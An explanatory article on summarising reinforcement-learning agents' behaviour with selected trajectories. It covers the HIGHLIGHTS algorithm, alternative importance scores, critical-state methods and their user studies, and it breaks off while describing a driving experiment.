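# Explaining agents by showing selected trajectories: how highlights summaries work and why they do not establish causes

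## The problem of showing a person how an agent behaves

A policy summary is a small set of moments from an agent's behaviour, usually short video clips, that a person watches to learn how the agent acts. These summaries belong to explainable reinforcement learning, the field that tries to make the behaviour of trained agents understandable to people. Most of the agents studied play video games, drive simulated cars or move around small grid worlds. The viewer may have to choose between two agents, or know when to take over from one.

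### Agents, policies and action values

In this literature, an agent is any system whose behaviour can be described formally or simulated. A self-driving car on a motorway is one example. At each moment the car is in a *state*, which consists of its speed, its lane, the gap to the vehicle ahead and the distance to the next exit. It picks an *action*, such as holding its speed, braking, changing lane or leaving the motorway. A new state follows, partly by chance, since the driver ahead might slow down. The car also receives a *reward*, a number that scores the immediate result. Its designers might set the reward at minus one for every minute on the road and minus several thousand for a collision. In reinforcement learning, the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can over time, often with later rewards discounted.

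The *policy* is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. It usually maps each state either to one action or to probabilities over the possible actions (Saulières, 2026, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*). In many recent agents the policy is a neural network, and inspecting its weights tells a person almost nothing about how the car will drive. A *trajectory* is a sequence of consecutive states and the actions the agent took in them, such as the twenty seconds in which the car closes on a lorry, pulls out and passes it.

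Almost everything that follows relies on the *action value*, written Q(s, a), which is the total future reward the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Suppose the destination is ten minutes beyond the next exit, and missing the exit makes the trip twenty-five minutes instead. If the agent loses one point per minute, leaving the motorway has an action value of −10 and staying on it has −25. A mile earlier, on an empty road, holding the speed might have had a value of −11 and easing off slightly −11.1. The choice at the exit matters far more because it changes the expected reward by 15 points, compared with 0.1 for the earlier choice. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018), which introduced an algorithm of that name for picking clips, draws the same contrast between a motorway exit and a city turning that the next turning could replace. Action values are the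 agent's own estimates, so they can be wrong, and each is a single number that doesn't explain why the agent expects that reward.

### Global and local explanations

A local explanation concerns one decision, such as why a car braked at a particular moment. *A Survey of Global Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Amitai and Amir, 2024) defines a global explanation as one that describes the agent's overall strategy or behaviour. *Summarizing agent strategies* (Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne, 2019) illustrates the difference with an agent that recommends medical treatment. A local explanation would give the reasons for prescribing a particular drug to a particular patient. A global summary would show patients in various conditions and the treatment the agent would assign to each. Most local explanations account for a decision after it has been made, whereas a summary should prepare the user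 for the agent's future behaviour.

Besides showing clips, researchers can explain a policy globally by building a simpler model, such as a decision tree, that imitates the policy and that a person can read. They have worked on readable policies far more than on summaries. In a review of over 250 papers, Saulières counts 88 works that produce an interpretable policy of some sort and 29 that summarise one, 13 of them using sequences of states and actions. A decision tree has an answer for every state, but Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) note in *SySLLM* that there is a trade-off between how accurately a simplified model matches the policy and how easily people can understand it. A clip is a true record of the actual policy at work, but it covers only a few seconds. A summary made of clips therefore aims to be global but shows only a handful of particular cases, from which the viewer has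 to generalise.

### Why watching the agent is a poor method

Watching an agent work can be a slow way to learn how it behaves. Amir and Amir call this the trivial solution and object that much of the footage will be dull (a self-driving car may sit in traffic for an hour) and that people may give up or stop paying attention before anything important happens. Most moments also reveal little about the agent. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) observe in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* that on an empty stretch of motorway, it makes no difference whether the car keeps its speed or goes slightly faster or slower. What the car does when the vehicle directly in front slams on its brakes matters a great deal, but an observer can watch hours of empty road without finding out.

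People also find it hard to stay attentive for long. *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021) reviews research on vigilance, the ability to keep looking out for infrequent events. Performance falls mainly in the first 15 minutes and then levels off over the next 30 to 90. The decline is more likely when the task is undemanding and the events are rare, as they are for someone supervising a partly automated car on a motorway. In one road study in the review, the car needed its driver only once every 150 to 250 miles. These findings come from people supervising a car as it drives, so they apply only loosely to someone reviewing a recording, who can pause and skip. However, viewers who do not yet know which parts matter cannot tell what to skip.

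Safety-critical events are also rare among the vast range of situations a car can meet. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) is named after this problem. Waymo (2026), which operates driverless cars, reported more than 220 million miles of autonomous driving up to the end of March 2026, the equivalent of over 250 human lifetimes behind the wheel, with 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers had in the same areas. Even one per cent of that driving would fill two and a half lifetimes. The crash rate is good evidence about average safety, but a passenger cannot tell from it which situations the car handles badly. Huang and colleagues made the same point about an imagined car with a million accident-free miles, and added that a passenger who discovers the weakness on the road may do so too late to recover.

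Amir and Amir tested a version of plain watching. Forty participants chose between agents that played a Pac-Man game, after seeing either clips that the algorithm had selected or the first clips from each agent's play, which the paper compares to watching until time runs out. Participants picked the better agent much less often after seeing the opening clips. These clips misled them most when the two agents differed most in skill, possibly because the strongest agent took more risks early on. A few short clips from the start of play are a poor substitute for patient observation, but the result suggests that an unselected sample can mislead people as well as bore them.

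Reviewing an agent's behavior also takes a lot of work outside games and cars. *Atlas* (2026) studied a tool for reviewing what an AI research agent did during a long run. The study collected 28 runs on topics that its 14 participants had proposed. The average run took 84 minutes and contained 170 artifacts for the user to make sense of.

### The formal task

Amir and Amir turn the problem into one of selection. The starting material is a set of execution traces, that is, records of the agent acting. From these, the task is to choose a set of k trajectories,

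T = ⟨t₁, …, tₖ⟩,

where each trajectory consists of l consecutive states and the actions the agent took in them:

⟨(sᵢ, aᵢ), …, (sᵢ₊ₗ₋₁, aᵢ₊ₗ₋₁)⟩.

The length l gives the viewer context, because a single second of driving would show very little. The budget k limits the time and mental effort the viewer must spend. In the Pac-Man experiments, k was 5 and l was 40, so a viewer saw 200 state-action pairs from each agent.

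Ten hours of motorway driving divide into 1,000 stretches of 36 seconds. A summary of five stretches lasts three minutes, and there are more than eight trillion ways to choose the five. The definition so far doesn't rank one set above another, so every selection method adds its own criterion. HIGHLIGHTS, for example, favours stretches around states where the best and worst actions differ most in action value.

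As an alternative to fixing the summary's length, Amir and colleagues propose looking for the smallest summary that carries some guarantee, such as coverage of the state space or of the features that describe it. For the motorway car, one might require at least one clip for every combination of wet or dry road, light or heavy traffic, and day or night. A viewer could manage those eight combinations, but ten such yes-or-no features would make 1,024. A coverage requirement can therefore include regions of behaviour that a fixed-length summary may leave out, but it may need more clips than anyone will watch. It also covers only what the chosen features describe. If nobody lists roadworks as a feature, the summary can meet the requirement without showing any.

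The two papers also start from different material. Amir and Amir use traces, which contain only the situations the agent encountered. The 2019 paper assumes access to a simulator of the agent, which can generate further behaviour.

### The framework of Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne

Choosing the clips is one part of a larger design that Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne sketched in *Agent Strategy Summarization* (2018) and expanded in their 2019 article. The design combines a method for extracting states, a way of representing them to people, and an interface. The 2019 article uses one example throughout, in which a human operator oversees robots searching for earthquake victims.

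State extraction means finding and ranking the situations worth showing. The operator will want to see what a robot does where a wrong move could bring down a ceiling. But a summary made only of near-collapses would be repetitive, so it should also cover fires, poor visibility and victims scattered over several places. The method might also consider how likely each situation is or, if the operator has to choose between robots, concentrate on situations in which the robots would act differently. The 2019 article adds the option of choosing examples from which a learner could reconstruct the policy. Both papers also suggest drawing on human judgement through "peer-designed agents". People are given an agent that lacks only a strategy, and they program in the one they would use themselves. Their programs show which situations people consider worth distinguishing.

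Representation is a problem because the agent's description of the world differs from the operator's. A rescue robot may act on raw readings from many sensors, while the operator thinks in terms of a map and the chance of collapse in each area. Translating the robot's states into the operator's terms makes the clips understandable and leaves fewer distinct states to choose from. Amir and colleagues consider this step hard and expect it to need domain experts or an analysis of many strategies.

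The interface determines what the user sees and can ask for. Video suits a car or a robot, but for an agent that gives investment advice, a plot of financial trends with the agent's actions listed beside it may work better. The framework also lets the user influence what is shown. A robot's operator could request a summary of the riskiest situations, or describe a scenario and ask what the robot would do in it. Much of the later work did not offer this control. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), which presents an interactive tool named ASQ-IT, describes the earlier local and global methods it reviews as static.

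Both framework papers are position pieces. The evidence for them at the time came from the Pac-Man experiments and early computational studies. Several of their central ideas, including that different goals call for different summaries, are hypotheses for others to test.

People need to know how an agent behaves for practical reasons. A user may have to choose between interchangeable systems, such as voice assistants. A surgeon who knows a surgical robot's strengths and weaknesses can work with it better. Someone must decide how much autonomy an agent should have, and a driver who can anticipate an autonomous car's behaviour will be readier when the car needs to hand over control. Huang and colleagues describe how clips might inform such decisions. Suppose people are shown the states in which a car treats stopping as essential, and one of them is an empty pedestrian crossing. One person may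 see the mistake and refuse to ride. Another may accept the ride but notice that no state shows a pedestrian crossing the road away from a marked crossing, and be ready to brake if that happens.

These uses require different knowledge. A person choosing between two agents only needs to rank them, but a person deciding when to take over from an agent must predict what it will do in a specific situation. Someone who ranks the agents correctly may still be unable to make that prediction. Amir and colleagues therefore list several tests for a summary, including whether users can tell which agent performs better, whether they can predict actions in situations they have not seen, how well they work with the agent afterwards, and whether their confidence matches their accuracy.

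### What a user may ask

A person who has watched five clips of the motorway car may first ask what the car does. The clips show this directly for the moments they contain, for example that the gap closed and the car braked. The viewer has to extrapolate to the rest of its driving. Admoni and colleagues, drawing on earlier experiments, report that people's interpretation of a policy depends strongly on which examples they saw.

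The user may also ask what the car would do elsewhere, say in snow, when all the recorded driving took place on dry roads. Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, describe an agent in a grid world that always starts in the top-left room and takes nearly the same route to its goal each time. Its records contain nothing about the top-right room, so no method of selecting from them can show how the agent would behave if it started there. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) similarly criticizes summaries that group an agent's states into clusters for often relying on limited sets of trajectories and typically lacking a formal check on how well they apply to new situations.

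The hardest question is why the car acted as it did. Suppose there is a lorry ahead in every clip where the car changes lane. The lorry may have caused the lane change, or the car may have been moving over for an exit on a stretch of road where lorries are common. The clips would look the same in both cases. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, caution that users should not assume causal relationships when an explanation provides only correlations. To tell the two possibilities apart, someone would have to remove the lorry and see whether the car still changes lane, or work out what the car would have done at that moment had the lorry not been there.

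## How HIGHLIGHTS selects its clips

Amir and Amir built HIGHLIGHTS to show what an agent does at the moments when its choice of action most affects its future reward. The algorithm needs the agent's policy and action values, plus a simulator in which the agent can act. Researchers still use it as the reference method for video summaries, and Admoni and colleagues call its diverse variant a standard benchmark. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) lists HIGHLIGHTS among the candidates for a planned test of whether explanations help an AI coding agent repair faulty reinforcement learning agents.

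### The importance score

The algorithm gives each state a score called its importance:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a),

where the maximum and the minimum run over all the actions available in s. The score is the gap between the reward the agent expects from its best action and the reward it expects from its worst. Suppose Pac-Man stands at a junction with a ghost close by on the right, and the agent's action values are 900 for up, 880 for left, 870 for down and 400 for right. The importance of that state is 500. In an empty corridor with values of 850 for left and 840 for right, it is 10.

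The score predates HIGHLIGHTS. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, credit it to Clouse, who used it in the 1990s to approximate how confident a learning agent was in a state. Torrey and Taylor used it to decide when a trained agent should suggest actions to a beginner, given a limited number of suggestions. The teacher should save its advice for moments when a single move can win or lose the game, rather than moments when any move will do. When they plotted the score over a typical game of Pac-Man, it rose in periodic peaks. HIGHLIGHTS applies much the same idea to a viewer's limited attention by showing the moments when the choice of move matters most.

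The formula does not include the action the agent took. A state gets the same score whether Pac-Man escapes from the ghost or walks into it, so a summary can contain failures as well as successes. Amir and Amir intended this, and contrast it with scouting videos made for sports teams, which often show only what a player did well. However, an agent that always takes the action it values most will fail in a clip only if its value estimates are wrong, it is unlucky, or every option is bad.

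### From scores to clips

HIGHLIGHTS selects clips while the agent plays. After each action, the algorithm adds the new state and action to a list of the latest l pairs, dropping the oldest pair if the list is full, and then computes the state's importance. It keeps candidates for the summary in a priority queue, a list that makes the least important entry easy to remove. While the queue holds fewer than k entries, a new state can enter whatever its importance. Once the queue is full, a new state enters only if it is more important than the least important entry, which it replaces.

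When a state enters the queue, the algorithm can't save its clip yet because the clip includes states that come after it. The algorithm waits a set number of steps and then copies the running list of recent states. In the published experiments, the clip length l was 40 states and the wait was 10 steps, so each clip showed the 29 states before the important state, the important state itself, and the 10 states after it.

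To keep clips from overlapping, the algorithm waits a set number of states after adding one to the summary before it can add another. Amir and Amir set this gap to 50 states, ran 50 simulated games for each summary, and kept five clips. Torrey and Taylor's version of the game, from which Amir and Amir took their description of states, ends after at most 2,000 steps. With that limit, 50 games yield up to 100,000 scored states, of which the viewer sees 200.

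Because of the gap, the five clips are not always centred on the five most important states. Danger often grows over several steps. If importance rises from 60 to 75 to 90 over three steps as a ghost closes in, and 60 is enough to enter the queue, the algorithm admits the state that scored 60 and skips the next two. The viewer still sees the peak, because it falls within the ten following steps, but the clip carries a score of 60, so a later state that scores 70 can displace it. The published pseudocode also never empties the running list between games, so a clip centred a few steps before Pac-Man's death would run on into the opening of the next game, unless the actual program handled this separately.

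Amir and Amir chose to select clips during play because it takes less time and memory than storing every game and searching the records afterwards. They add that the method would also work on stored records, where a program could look at a whole peak before deciding which state to keep.

The right settings depend on the task. Admoni and colleagues used a small grid world in which the agent must find a key and unlock a door. Their best agent finished in about 20 steps on average, so a 40-step clip would have covered about two whole attempts. They used a context length of 5 and kept 20 highlights from 300 attempts.

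### HIGHLIGHTS-DIV

If the most important situations in a game resemble each other, HIGHLIGHTS will fill the summary with near-copies. Amir and Amir therefore wrote a variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which compares each new state with the most similar state already in the summary. The new state replaces that one only if it is more important.

Suppose the budget is two clips (k = 2) and four states arrive with importances of 3, 8, 7 and 5, far enough apart to satisfy the required gap between clips. The states scoring 8 and 7 are escapes from a ghost, and those scoring 3 and 5 are chances to eat a power pellet.

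| Arriving state | HIGHLIGHTS then holds | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV then holds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (power pellet) | 3 | 3 |
| 8 (escape) | 3 and 8 | 3 and 8 |
| 7 (escape) | 8 and 7 | 3 and 8 |
| 5 (power pellet) | 8 and 7 | 8 and 5 |

When the 7 arrives, HIGHLIGHTS compares it with the lowest score in the queue, which is 3, and replaces the 3. It then rejects the 5, which is lower than the 7. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares the 7 with the other escape, the 8, and rejects it. It then compares the 5 with the other power pellet, the 3, and replaces the 3 with the 5. The diverse summary has a total importance of 13 rather than 15, but it shows two kinds of situation instead of one.

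The result of the diverse rule depends on the order in which states arrive. If the same four states had arrived in the order 8, 7, 3, 5, the two escapes would have filled the empty places first. The rule would then have compared each power pellet with the escape it resembled more and rejected the pellet as less important, so the summary would have ended as 8 and 7 after all. Over fifty games, the algorithm has many chances to meet varied states early, but the rule doesn't guarantee variety.

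It also needs a measure of how far apart two states are. When each state is described by a list of features, Amir and Amir suggest using the straight-line distance between the lists. Two scenes that look different to a person may count as close if the features don't capture the difference.

### Two experiments with Ms. Pac-Man

Amir and Amir tested both versions on a Pac-Man game in which ordinary pellets earn 10 points and power pellets earn 50. A power pellet also makes the ghosts edible for a short time, and each ghost eaten earns 200 points. Otherwise, the ghosts chase Pac-Man 80% of the time and move at random the rest.

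The three agents differed only in how long they had trained. The weakest averaged 2,262 points after 200 practice games, the middle one 2,732 after 400, and the strongest 3,826 after 2,000. Torrey and Taylor report that in their version of the game, random moves earn about 250 points and a perfect game would earn 5,600, so even the weakest agent had learned a good deal. The weakest and middle agents were the hardest pair to tell apart because their averages differed by only 470 points.

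Amir and Amir recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk. After reading the rules and passing a quiz, participants watched videos of two agents side by side, both made by the same selection method. The videos hid the score. Participants chose the agent they would want to play on their behalf and earned ten cents for each correct choice. Each person judged all three pairs of agents under all three methods, making nine choices, and rated their confidence in each from 1 to 7. In a second task, participants saw two summaries of one agent, made by different methods, and rated which helped them more in assessing it.

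The paper reports its results as odds ratios. The odds of a correct choice are the number of correct choices divided by the number of wrong ones, and the odds ratio divides the odds under one method by the odds under another. For example, if people chose correctly 70% of the time with random clips, an odds ratio of 2.38 in favour of HIGHLIGHTS would mean they chose correctly about 85% of the time with its clips. Amir and Amir count ratios between 1.5 and 3 as small effects, between 3 and 5 as medium and above 5 as large.

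The first experiment, with 40 participants, compared HIGHLIGHTS with the opening clips of each agent's play and with clips drawn at random from all of it. The odds ratio in favor of HIGHLIGHTS was 12.09 against the opening clips, which were misleading, and 2.38 against random clips. HIGHLIGHTS did significantly better than the opening clips for every pair of agents, but significantly better than random clips only for the pair of the middle and strongest agents. Amir and Amir's explanation is that the two weaker agents play so similarly that no summary makes the choice easy, while the weakest and strongest differ so much that random clips are enough.

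Participants also tended to rate HIGHLIGHTS summaries as more helpful. On a 7-point scale where 4 means no preference, the median rating was 6 against opening clips and 5 against random ones. The preference was significant only for the strongest agent, which could lure ghosts towards a power pellet and then eat them. The HIGHLIGHTS summary showed this skill, but the opening clips did not, and only some of the random summaries did. A weak agent has fewer skills to show, so its summaries differ less.

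In the second experiment, 48 new participants compared HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, HIGHLIGHTS and random clips. Both algorithms again beat random selection, this time for every pair of agents. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV did significantly better than HIGHLIGHTS only for the hardest pair, the agents with 200 and 400 training games (odds ratio 4.2).

| Comparison | Participants | Odds ratio for a correct choice | Pairs of agents with a significant difference |
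|---|---|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS over opening clips | 40 | 12.09 | all three |
| HIGHLIGHTS over random clips | 40 | 2.38 | 400 against 2,000 games |
| HIGHLIGHTS over random clips | 48 | 3.06 | all three |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV over random clips | 48 | 5.15 | all three |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV over HIGHLIGHTS | 48 | 4.2 (hardest pair only) | 200 against 400 games |

The evidence for choosing important moments over random ones is fairly solid, since the advantage held up with new participants. When Amir and Amir pooled the data from both experiments, it was significant for all three pairs. The evidence for diversity is weaker. Adding it improved people's assessments in one pair out of three, though Amir and colleagues wrote in 2019 that it had improved them substantially. People using basic HIGHLIGHTS also did worse on that pair than participants in the first experiment had, which widened the gap, although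 the difference remained significant in the pooled data.

Participants' comments suggest that the result for the hardest pair may depend on the particular clips they saw, which is another reason for caution. Many said that the weakest agent's diverse summary showed a ghost catching Pac-Man, or that the middle agent's showed Pac-Man eating ghosts. Random clips could vary between participants, but each algorithm appears to have supplied a single summary per agent. If so, all 48 participants judged the hardest pair from the same few clips. The statistics are then evidence that other viewers would probably react to those clips in the same way, but not that another run of HIGHLIGHTS-DIV would produce equally revealing ones.

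Participants who were asked which summaries they preferred showed an even less clear preference for diversity. They slightly preferred the diverse summary of the middle agent, though not significantly, and had no preference between the two summaries of the strongest agent. When they compared basic HIGHLIGHTS with random clips, the median was again 5, and the preference was again significant only for the strongest agent.

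### Confidence and correctness

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had chosen correctly. In the first experiment, they chose more accurately with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips on one pair, the middle agent against the strongest, but were no more confident with one kind of summary than with the other. Accuracy did not differ significantly on the remaining two pairs, yet confidence was higher with random clips for one (odds ratio 2.2) and with HIGHLIGHTS for the other (2.3). Amir and Amir label both results as the easiest comparison, so it is unclear which result belongs to which pair.

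Confidence and performance were similarly mismatched in the second experiment. Participants chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were equally confident with both. They were more confident with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV than with basic HIGHLIGHTS on the hardest pair, where they chose significantly better, and on the easiest pair, where they did not.

Amir and Amir suspect that viewers think a short summary is sufficient because they don't know what it omits. That would explain why good and poor selections can leave people equally certain. It also means a designer cannot judge a summary by asking viewers how sure they feel.

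### Limits of the score

Amir and Amir point out several weaknesses of their method, including that the score depends on the worst available action, however absurd. In the motorway example, the car's choice would score 15 at the exit and 0.1 a mile earlier. If the car could also swerve into the barrier, an action worth −5,000 in both places, the scores would become 4,990 and 4,989, and an action the car would never take would have nearly erased the difference between a real decision and a trivial one.

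The problem grows with the number of actions, because a longer list is more likely to contain a disastrous one. Pac-Man has at most four moves and often fewer, so the experiments did little to test for this problem. The score was better suited to its earlier use in teaching. *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) says the formula pessimistically assumes that the student will take the worst action, which is sensible with a beginner. HIGHLIGHTS, however, applies the formula to a trained agent that chooses its own actions.

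A wide range can also hide that the agent had several good options, a criticism Clifford F, Jay and colleagues (2025) make in *Know your Trajectory*. At the junction described earlier, for example, three of the four moves were worth nearly the same, and any competent player would have avoided the fourth. Later researchers have often changed the formula but kept the name. *I Don't Think So* (2021) uses HIGHLIGHTS as its baseline but scores a state by the gap between the best and second-best actions. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) varies its definition of importance between environments because the available actions differ. Results for "HIGHLIGHTS" in later papers may therefore not apply to the range score.

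The score also relies on the agent's own estimates. If a car has never learned that pedestrians may step out from between parked vans, its estimates of reward will be much the same at any speed on such a street. The state will score low and the summary will leave it out, even though someone deciding whether to ride in the car would especially want to see it. Amir and Amir warn that low-quality agents in particular may not recognise the states that people consider important. This is a second possible reason they give for why participants clearly preferred HIGHLIGHTS only for the strongest agent, since the other two had less accurate action values. The experiments cannot separate this from the simpler explanation that weak agents have less to show. One remedy they propose is to combine the importance scores of several agents, so that the summary depends less on one agent's blind spots.

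Selecting clips by each agent's own values also makes agents harder to compare. Two agents may rate different situations as important, so a viewer may see one flee from ghosts and the other collect power pellets.

Finally, a HIGHLIGHTS summary doesn't show how often a situation arises. A state that occurred once in fifty games and one that occurred in every game each get a single clip. This matters because viewers reason from single events. One participant in the second experiment preferred the middle agent because the weakest "gets caught by the ghosts at least once". In Torrey and Taylor's version of the game, every game that ends before the step limit ends with a ghost catching Pac-Man, so strong agents get caught too. The participant was right, but one capture is weak evidence for that answer. Amir and Amir concluded that a summary should convey how likely its states are, so that people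 don't give particular events too much or too little weight.

### Consequential and typical moments

The importance score selects consequential moments, which may be quite unlike the agent's usual behaviour. Random sampling instead gives every stretch of play the same chance of selection, so its summaries tend to show mostly the situations the agent meets most often.

Suppose the motorway car spends 95% of its time on open road and 5% in difficult situations such as merging or emergency braking. Five randomly chosen moments will include no difficult situations about 77% of the time. A viewer who sees only open road gets a fair idea of an ordinary trip but learns nothing about how the car brakes in an emergency. If HIGHLIGHTS instead returns five difficult situations, the viewer learns how the car handles them but could easily conclude that its journeys are mostly near misses.

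Whether a summary should show consequential or typical moments depends on what the viewer has to judge. The Pac-Man participants had to pick the stronger player, and strong players differ from weak ones mainly when a ghost is near or a power pellet is within reach, so consequential moments suited that task. Someone who wants to know how comfortable the car's ordinary driving is, or how often it will need help, has to see typical moments. The 2018 experiments did not test questions of that kind.

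*Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tested how well people could judge an agent's usual behaviour from short clips. In the experiment, 77 people watched clips of three agents playing Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a road and then a river. They then said, among other things, where on the board each agent normally spent its time. One agent played well, another saw cars from too far away and crossed the road overcautiously, and the third had learned from a huge penalty to always avoid the river. The study scored the difference between the viewers' answers and the agents' real behaviour from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different).

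Clips of the states that each agent visited most often gave viewers an accurate picture of the good player (0.03) and of the one that avoided the river (0.07). Clips of high points, the states that an agent valued at least as much as any that could come next, worked nearly as well for the good player (0.09) but badly for the river-avoider (0.60). The high points were not chosen by the range score, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about HIGHLIGHTS. It shows, though, that clips selected for their value to the agent can give a false idea of how it spends its time.

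Showing viewers the most-visited states did not guarantee accuracy either. Viewers who saw those states were far off about the overcautious agent (0.55). Choosing the few most common states differs from sampling in proportion to time, because a player may spend most of a game in many situations that are each rare.

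## Other rules for choosing which moments to show

HIGHLIGHTS ranks states by the range of their action values. Other researchers have applied different formulas to the same values. Some have instead picked moments by how often they occur, or by whether every successful run passes through them. Viewers can see different clips of the same agent depending on which rule is used.

### Gap, average and entropy

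The closest relatives of the range score are the gap between the best and second-best action values, which *I Don't Think So* used, and the best value minus the average of all the values. Another option uses action probabilities instead. The entropy of an agent's action distribution,

H(π(·|s)) = −Σ π(a|s) ln π(a|s),

is zero if the agent always takes the same action in state s, and highest if it picks every action equally often. Low entropy therefore marks a state in which the agent has a firm preference.

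Suppose an agent has three actions in each of three states, A, B and C, with the action values (Q) shown below. To calculate entropy, suppose it picks each action with probability proportional to e^Q, so higher-valued actions are more likely.

| Score | A: 10, 9.8, 0 | B: 6, 1, 1 | C: 4, 3.5, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst (range) | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Best minus second-best (gap) | 0.2 | 5 | 0.5 |
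| Best minus average | 3.40 | 3.33 | 0.50 |
| Entropy (lower means more important) | 0.69 | 0.08 | 1.02 |

A ranks first by range, B ranks first by gap and by entropy, and the two score almost the same on best minus average. In A, the agent has to avoid one terrible action and either of the others will do, as when a car can pass a stopped lorry on the left or the right. The gap score would leave out this moment however bad the crash would be. In B, only one action will do, as when a road has only one lane open. A viewer should see A to check whether the car avoids obvious disasters, and B to check whether it finds the only way through.

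Averages depend on how many actions the designers listed. If a car can take twenty actions, nineteen worth 10 and one worth 0, the range is still 10, but the best value exceeds the average by only 0.5. Spielberg and Azaria (2022), in *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning*, use the variance of action values to estimate how critical a state is, and they describe the same weakness in it. On a straight, empty road, a sudden turn could put a car into a wall, yet the variance may be low because most actions there make little difference. They suggest weighting each action by the probability that the agent takes it, which may come closer to what people regard as critical.

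*Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return* (2020) defines a state's importance as how much choosing an action there reduces the variance of the total reward, and counts the top 10% of states as critical. That reduction, averaged over the possible choices, equals the probability-weighted variance of the action values, so the two proposals are nearly the same. If the probabilities come from an agent that always takes the same action in a given state, both measures are zero there, even if much depends on that action.

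Entropy has a related problem because it reflects how decisive the agent is in general. If the probabilities in the example were proportional to e^(20Q), entropy would be about 0.09 in A and below 0.001 in B and C. State C, where little is at stake, would then count as more important than A.

Even scores with the same name can rank moments differently. In *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sequeira, Hostetler and Gervasio (2022) define "riskiness" as the range of action values. But their agent for the strategy game StarCraft II learned action probabilities directly, so there they used the difference between the two highest probabilities. In the example, A scores higher than B under the first version (10 to 5), but B scores higher than A under the second (0.98 to 0.10). The researchers ran no user study, so it is unknown which version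 would help viewers more.

### Measuring the cost of wrong actions

In *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024) argue that scores of this kind miss some critical situations and flag some harmless ones, and that there has been no standard for counting these errors. They propose a standard called true criticality, which is the reward expected if the agent follows its policy from a given moment, minus the reward expected if it first takes n random actions and then returns to its policy. To estimate it, a program saves the simulator's state at that moment, lets the agent play on, and then reloads the state many times to try random actions. If the simulator can't save its state, it must be able to replay identically from the start.

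When n is 1, true criticality is closely related to best minus average, because the expected return of a random action is the average of the action values. The two measures agree if the agent takes its best action and its values are correct. They can differ if the values are wrong or if the danger appears only after several bad moves. On a wide road, for example, one bad steering command may do no harm, while ten in a row may put the car in a ditch.

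These simulations are too slow to run while an agent is working. Grushin and colleagues therefore measured how a quick score relates to true criticality, and used the relationship to calculate a safety margin, which is the number of random actions the agent can take, with high confidence, before the expected loss exceeds a chosen limit. In the Atari game Beamrider, 47% of one agent's losses fell within the lowest 5% of safety margins. That is far better than chance, but more than half of the losses came at moments with larger margins. Speed matters less for a summary, which can be made after the agent has finished playing. A designer with a suitable simulator could rank recorded moments by their measured loss instead of relying on the agent's own estimates.

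### Critical states

Huang and colleagues call a state critical if the agent strongly prefers a few actions over the rest. They give two definitions, each with a threshold t:

H(π(·|s)) < t

max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) > t

The first needs only the policy's action probabilities, and the second needs action values. An agent trained only to collect reward may settle on one action in every state, in which case its entropy would mark every state as critical. Huang and colleagues therefore used maximum-entropy training, which adds a bonus for acting unpredictably. At each step the agent receives

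R + α H(π(·|s)),

where R is the ordinary reward and α sets the size of the bonus. On an empty road, the agent gains by varying its steering because nothing depends on it. When the car in front brakes hard, random steering would cost more than the bonus is worth, so the agent acts decisively. The strength of its preference then reflects how much it believes is at stake.

Even with this training, Huang and colleagues found action values more reliable than entropy, because an agent can raise its entropy by exploiting quirks of the simulator. For instance, if a simulator caps the steering angle, all commands beyond the cap have the same effect, so an agent could vary them freely while always turning as hard as it can.

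A viewer is supposed to compare the states the agent treats as critical with those they consider critical themselves. The agent's set might include a harmless state (a false positive), lack an important one (a false negative), or show the wrong action. A viewer who finds no obvious error can deploy the agent, and should then take control in any critical situation unlike those in the set. This method requires viewers to notice which critical states the set leaves out.

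The first of two experiments tested this with the game Pong and 72 participants in six groups. Five groups saw sets of critical states that the researchers had composed by hand, and each set contained at most one kind of error. The sixth group only read that the policy won 95% of the time. Participants then rated the policy and said whether they would take control in each of six situations, two of which were critical.

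Participants who saw a wrong action rated the policy significantly worse than those who saw a correct set. They trusted it less, were less willing to deploy it and thought it needed more help. Leaving out critical states or including unnecessary ones did not significantly change the ratings. One set with missing states, for example, had none in which the paddle had to move up at once to reach the ball, which implied that the policy would miss such shots. People who saw sets with missing or unnecessary states took control a little more often, but the difference could be chance (p = 0.11).

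Huang and colleagues suggest that people gave the policy the benefit of the doubt because Pong is simple. The experiment had only about twelve people per group, so it could also have missed a modest effect. Even among people who saw the correct examples, almost half chose to take control in a critical situation, although the examples had shown the policy handling a similar one.

The second experiment used two policies trained to steer a car past slower traffic on a simulated motorway, one for 10,000 iterations and the other for 3,000. They crashed at similar rates, once per 700 and once per 640 time steps, but the less trained policy failed in a few simple situations that the other handled. From 10,000 time steps of each policy's driving, the researchers took the most critical 10% of states, grouped them into ten clusters, and showed how the policy acted in the most critical state of each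 cluster. Each of the 60 participants saw both policies by one method, either these critical states or, for comparison, random states or one minute of continuous driving.

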